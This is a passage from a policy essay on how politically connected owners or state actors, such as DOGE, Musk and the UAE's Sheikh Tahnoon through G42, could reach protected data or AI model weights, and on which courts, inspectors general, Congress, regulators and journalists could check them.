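The best evidence of how far a connected individual can get into protected data comes from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. That day he ordered agencies to give it full access to their unclassified records and systems, as far as the law allowed. Trump said publicly that he had put Musk in charge, but White House lawyers told a court that Musk was only an adviser with no power to make decisions.

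DOGE staff soon asked for access to the Treasury system that pays out trillions of dollars a year and to Social Security records of people's earnings, health and bank accounts. They also sought federal personnel files and student-loan data. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted and left within days. Michelle King, the acting head of Social Security, left after a similar dispute.

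Judges quickly restricted DOGE's access to government data, but later rulings loosened or lifted the restrictions. One judge blocked access to the Treasury's payment systems on 8 February, and a second later let team members in after training and vetting. In March a judge in Maryland ruled that DOGE had not shown why it needed such wide access to Social Security data. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling on 6 June, with three justices dissenting, which let the team back in. An appeals court also lifted a ban on DOGE's access to personnel and student-loan records.

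Two whistleblowers alleged that the access went further than the courts knew:

- Daniel Berulis, who worked on computer systems at the National Labor Relations Board, said in April 2025 that DOGE staff had received accounts with almost unlimited powers. He had then seen about 10 gigabytes leave the network, and found that someone had switched off monitoring tools. The board denied that there had been a breach.
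- Charles Borges, Social Security's chief data officer, said in August 2025 that DOGE had copied records of more than 300 million people to a cloud system without proper security checks. The agency replied that the data was safe and that it knew of no leak.

Berulis's allegation is especially relevant because the labour board was pursuing SpaceX at the time for firing the employees who had criticised Musk. SpaceX could have learned from the board's files what evidence there was against it. There is no public evidence that Musk or SpaceX received any of the files.

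In January 2026 the Justice Department confirmed part of what critics had feared when it corrected statements it had made to the court in the Social Security case. It disclosed that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and that the agency could not tell exactly what was on it. One member of the team had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to look for voter fraud. Another had sent a locked file, believed to hold the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, to officials including Steve Davis, a long-standing aide to Musk. In March the Washington Post reported an allegation that a former DOGE engineer had taken Social Security databases to a private employer. The engineer denied it.

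These events show that a president's order can get a friend's team past officials who would otherwise refuse, though they do not show that Musk took government data for his companies. The government took about ten months to correct the record, and by then nobody could say where all the data had gone. But DOGE entered systems that the president's own appointees ran. Anthropic's engineers do not work for the president, and no executive order obliges them to create an account for anyone.

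### How quickly the friendship failed

Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. He left the government at the end of May 2025, and within a week he and Trump were insulting each other in public over a tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Tesla's shares fell 14% that day. Musk said SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. In July he announced a new political party.

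The quarrel did not last either. Trump and Musk shook hands at a memorial service in September 2025, and Musk attended a White House dinner in November. Trump renominated Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk's, to run NASA, having withdrawn his nomination just before the quarrel. By early 2026, Musk was donating to Republican candidates again. The two men have been allies again since then, but either could easily end the alliance.

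An owner who relied on officials to protect him when he committed a crime would be taking a serious risk, because they would know what he had done and could use it against him after a quarrel. But the government depends on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites, so it has reason not to punish the company even when the president is angry. Trump did not carry out his threat to cancel the company's contracts.

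### An owner who belongs to the state

In the United Arab Emirates, the owner is part of the government, so he does not need allies there. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, chairs G42, the technology company that is building and hosting the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI announced the site in May 2025 and is to operate it with Oracle. The site is planned to have one gigawatt of computing capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and is part of a campus that could grow to five gigawatts.

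If Tahnoon wanted to read the traffic there, he would not have to persuade a prosecutor to ignore it or a judge to authorise it. The country has no free press or opposition parties that could expose him. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular messaging app, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. G42 was listed as the app's shareholder. ToTok's makers denied that it spied on anyone.

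The main limits on him come from the US government. It controls exports of the most advanced chips, and the Emirates has agreed with it to tighten rules to stop chips from reaching countries such as China. American companies are to run much of the campus. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that G42 met strict security and reporting requirements.

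The conditions on weights are much less clear. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply and in the same week it announced the Emirati campus. The Commerce Department can still restrict particular models, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI could keep its strongest models out of Abu Dhabi, or run them there only on hardware it controls.

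Chip controls give the United States continuing influence, because G42 will need newer chips every year or two. The controls can only deter theft, since withholding chips would not recover a copied model. The officials who enforce the conditions also have ties to Tahnoon. Days before Trump's second inauguration, an investment company backed by Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million, the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026. The White House denied any conflict of interest. But Tahnoon chairs MGX, an investment fund with stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so he would lose money if one of their models leaked.

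### Who could stop them

American judges have been the most effective check so far, and they have sometimes acted quickly. A court restricted DOGE at the Treasury less than three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Lin first blocked the measures against Anthropic in late March, within a month of Hegseth's announcement. But copying weights can take minutes once someone is inside a server, and a judge can act only after someone has noticed and sued. Judges also defer to the military. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with the military "during an active military conflict".

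Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, should be well placed to discover whether officials had helped an owner. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them. Their replacements can still investigate, but may hesitate to do so because their predecessors were dismissed.

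Congress can withdraw a power by not renewing it, as it did with Section 702, and much of the Defense Production Act also needs regular renewal. Congress is worse at investigating a president's friends. Its committees can force witnesses to testify, but the majority party decides whom to call, so this check is weakest when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

Other technology companies have reason to object, since the government could use the same powers against them. Clearinghouse's copy of the docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from technology trade associations, employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The competitors' support is limited,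 however, because OpenAI's employees signed in a personal capacity and OpenAI itself had taken the Pentagon's business.

Friendly officials in Washington cannot protect an owner from foreign regulators. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking its rules on online platforms. Later that month the State Department responded by barring Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed those rules, from the United States. A European regulator that found SpaceX reading its citizens' conversations could still impose a fine or tell companies to stop sending data to Memphis, but it would have to expect retaliation and could not search the data centres there.

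Journalists revealed much of what the public knows about DOGE, usually because employees talked to them. A theft from a data centre would be harder to expose. It might involve only a few people the owner had picked, whereas DOGE's staff had to deal with thousands of civil servants, many of whom disliked what they saw. If officials had classified the work, a technician who spoke to a reporter could also go to prison.
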